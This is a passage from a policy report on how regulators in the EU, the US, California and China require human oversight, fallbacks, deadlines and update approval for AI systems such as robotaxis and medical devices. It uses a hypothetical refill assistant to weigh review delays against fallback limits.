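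The company that makes the system has to provide for this oversight, and the organisation that uses it has to supply the people. Article 26 requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial guide. A clinic that gives a nurse a stop button but expects the nurse to phone a manager before pressing it would probably not meet the authority requirement. Article 14 sets no response time. It covers oversight of a system in use, but not who at the maker may withdraw an update from every customer.

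The requirement for fallbacks is weaker. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and makers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. Those measures "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a maker could comply in some other way. This flexibility makes sense for a hiring program that can simply stop, but a fallback is hard to avoid for a product that users can't do without, such as an insulin pump.

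CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) addresses operators of systems that control physical equipment, such as dams and water treatment plants. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies from seven countries in total. The guidance advises operators to include AI in their incident response plans. It also lists ways in which AI can make recovery harder:

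- Staff may lose the skills to run equipment by hand.
- False alarms can cause needless shutdowns and distract operators.
- A model whose decisions nobody can explain takes longer to repair.

SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* reports that the guidance's closing section emphasises human decisions, failsafe mechanisms and the detection of unusual behaviour. Operators are not legally required to follow this advice.

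California's regulations are much more specific about the people who help robotaxis remotely. They distinguish remote drivers, who steer or brake in real time, from remote assistants, who only advise the car. Both need training and a valid driving licence, which can be foreign, so companies can still use staff abroad. Remote drivers must also have held a licence for at least three years and have no points on it for negligent driving. Both must be able to immobilise the car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow emergency workers' instructions. The ability to immobilise the car matters because a remote worker who can only offer advice can't stop a car that doesn't follow it.

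### Deadlines for acting

Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a maker that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the AI Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also tell distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use the system. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the maker must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities. "Reason to think" is a low threshold, so a company can't wait until it has proved the fault. But the duty covers only high-risk systems that may breach the Act, so a chatbot that isn't high-risk could become much worse after an update without triggering it.

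The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes how local emergency officials can electronically close an area to driverless cars. Within two minutes of receiving the message, a company must direct its cars to leave the area, and no more may enter. An outsider can check whether the company meets this deadline, but it applies only to giving the instruction. A car stuck in a crowd may take much longer to leave, and one that has lost its connection may never receive the instruction.

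The other deadline is for answering phone calls. Since July 1, 2026, companies have had to run a dedicated line for emergency services whenever their cars are on public roads. Someone who knows the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds, so a recorded message or a general call centre doesn't count. Emergency workers beside a car must also be able to use it to reach remote staff within 30 seconds. Waymo's hotline fell far short of this standard during the blackout.

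Companies must also report each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. The report must include how long the car stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once. The DMV previously learned of such stops from social media and the news.

### How regulators restrict a product and let it return

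A regulator also needs steps smaller than a shutdown. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency vehicles in August 2023, the DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke the company's permit. It instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. The 2026 regulations let the DMV order such a cut, limit where, when and in what weather a company's cars drive, or require a person on board. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data on how it has dealt with the problem. When California banned Waymo from freeways in November 2026, it likewise left the rest of the service running.

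Police can now issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but these notices carry no set penalty, according to the Assembly's briefing. In the EU, the AI Office can order a company to comply if it supervises the system involved, and can then fine the company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to do so. For a company with €3.65 billion in annual turnover, that is up to €500,000 a day. The Office must first share its preliminary findings and then allow a reasonable time to comply, so this procedure is better suited to a company that refuses to repair a known fault than to an emergency.

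China restricted its whole self-driving car industry after Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the authorities suspended new permits for highly automated cars nationwide and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews. Companies couldn't add cars, start new tests or expand to more cities, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). The pause also affected Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide. This was reasonable if their cars might share the fault, but it gave a company with a better design no way to show that its design was better.

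San Vicente reported that the pause ended in July. Baidu's service in Wuhan has only partly resumed since then. The authorities don't appear to have published the cause of the stoppage, so outsiders can't judge whether the conditions for ending the pause were right.

### Should a regulator approve updates first?

Regulators and companies disagree about whether an update should need approval before release. An outside reviewer isn't under a deadline or defending months of their own work, so they may reject an update that the company's staff would let through. But a reviewer who relies on the company's tests will miss the problems those tests miss. For example, a regulator looking at OpenAI's test results for the GPT-4o update might well have approved it, as OpenAI did.

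Approval also delays repairs. A review of the update Tesla withdrew in October 2021 might have caught the fault that made cars brake for no reason. But some cars had no automatic emergency braking until Tesla's correction arrived, and they would have stayed without it during a month-long review of that correction.

The harm from a delay depends on how long the product can run safely without the repair. Suppose the refill assistant has a fault that causes three wrong refills a day, and reviewing the repair takes 60 days. If the assistant keeps ordering, the delay causes 180 wrong refills. The company can prevent most of them by switching to a reduced-function mode, but clinicians can approve every refill for only 2 days, and the fixed rules are safe for only 16 days. The review must therefore finish before the fallback's time limit. For the same reason, a company should never need approval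 to restrict or stop its product, only to restore or expand it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers submit planned changes for review in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop, test and release them, and what effects they could have. The agency reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then release each change in the plan without a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr, adds that the update procedures include monitoring in real use and criteria for rollback.

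If the refill assistant counted as a medical device, its plan might allow the company to retrain the model every three months on recent refills. Each new version would go through the company's usual staged release, with the same thresholds for withdrawing it. Letting the assistant prescribe a new medicine would fall outside the plan and would probably need a new application.

The FDA labelled the 2024 version of the guidance nonbinding, so a maker may propose another approach. But the maker must still by law get its device authorised, and without a plan it may have to apply again for a change that a plan would have covered.

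The compromise works best for routine improvements. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that a plan should contain only a limited number of specific changes, whereas a chatbot's developer may change prompts, filters and tools every week. A plan also can't describe the repair for a fault nobody has foreseen. It could still include returning to the last authorised version and switching off a function, two responses that suit many unforeseen faults. The maker could then act immediately and apply for approval of the permanent repair while patients use the older or reduced version.
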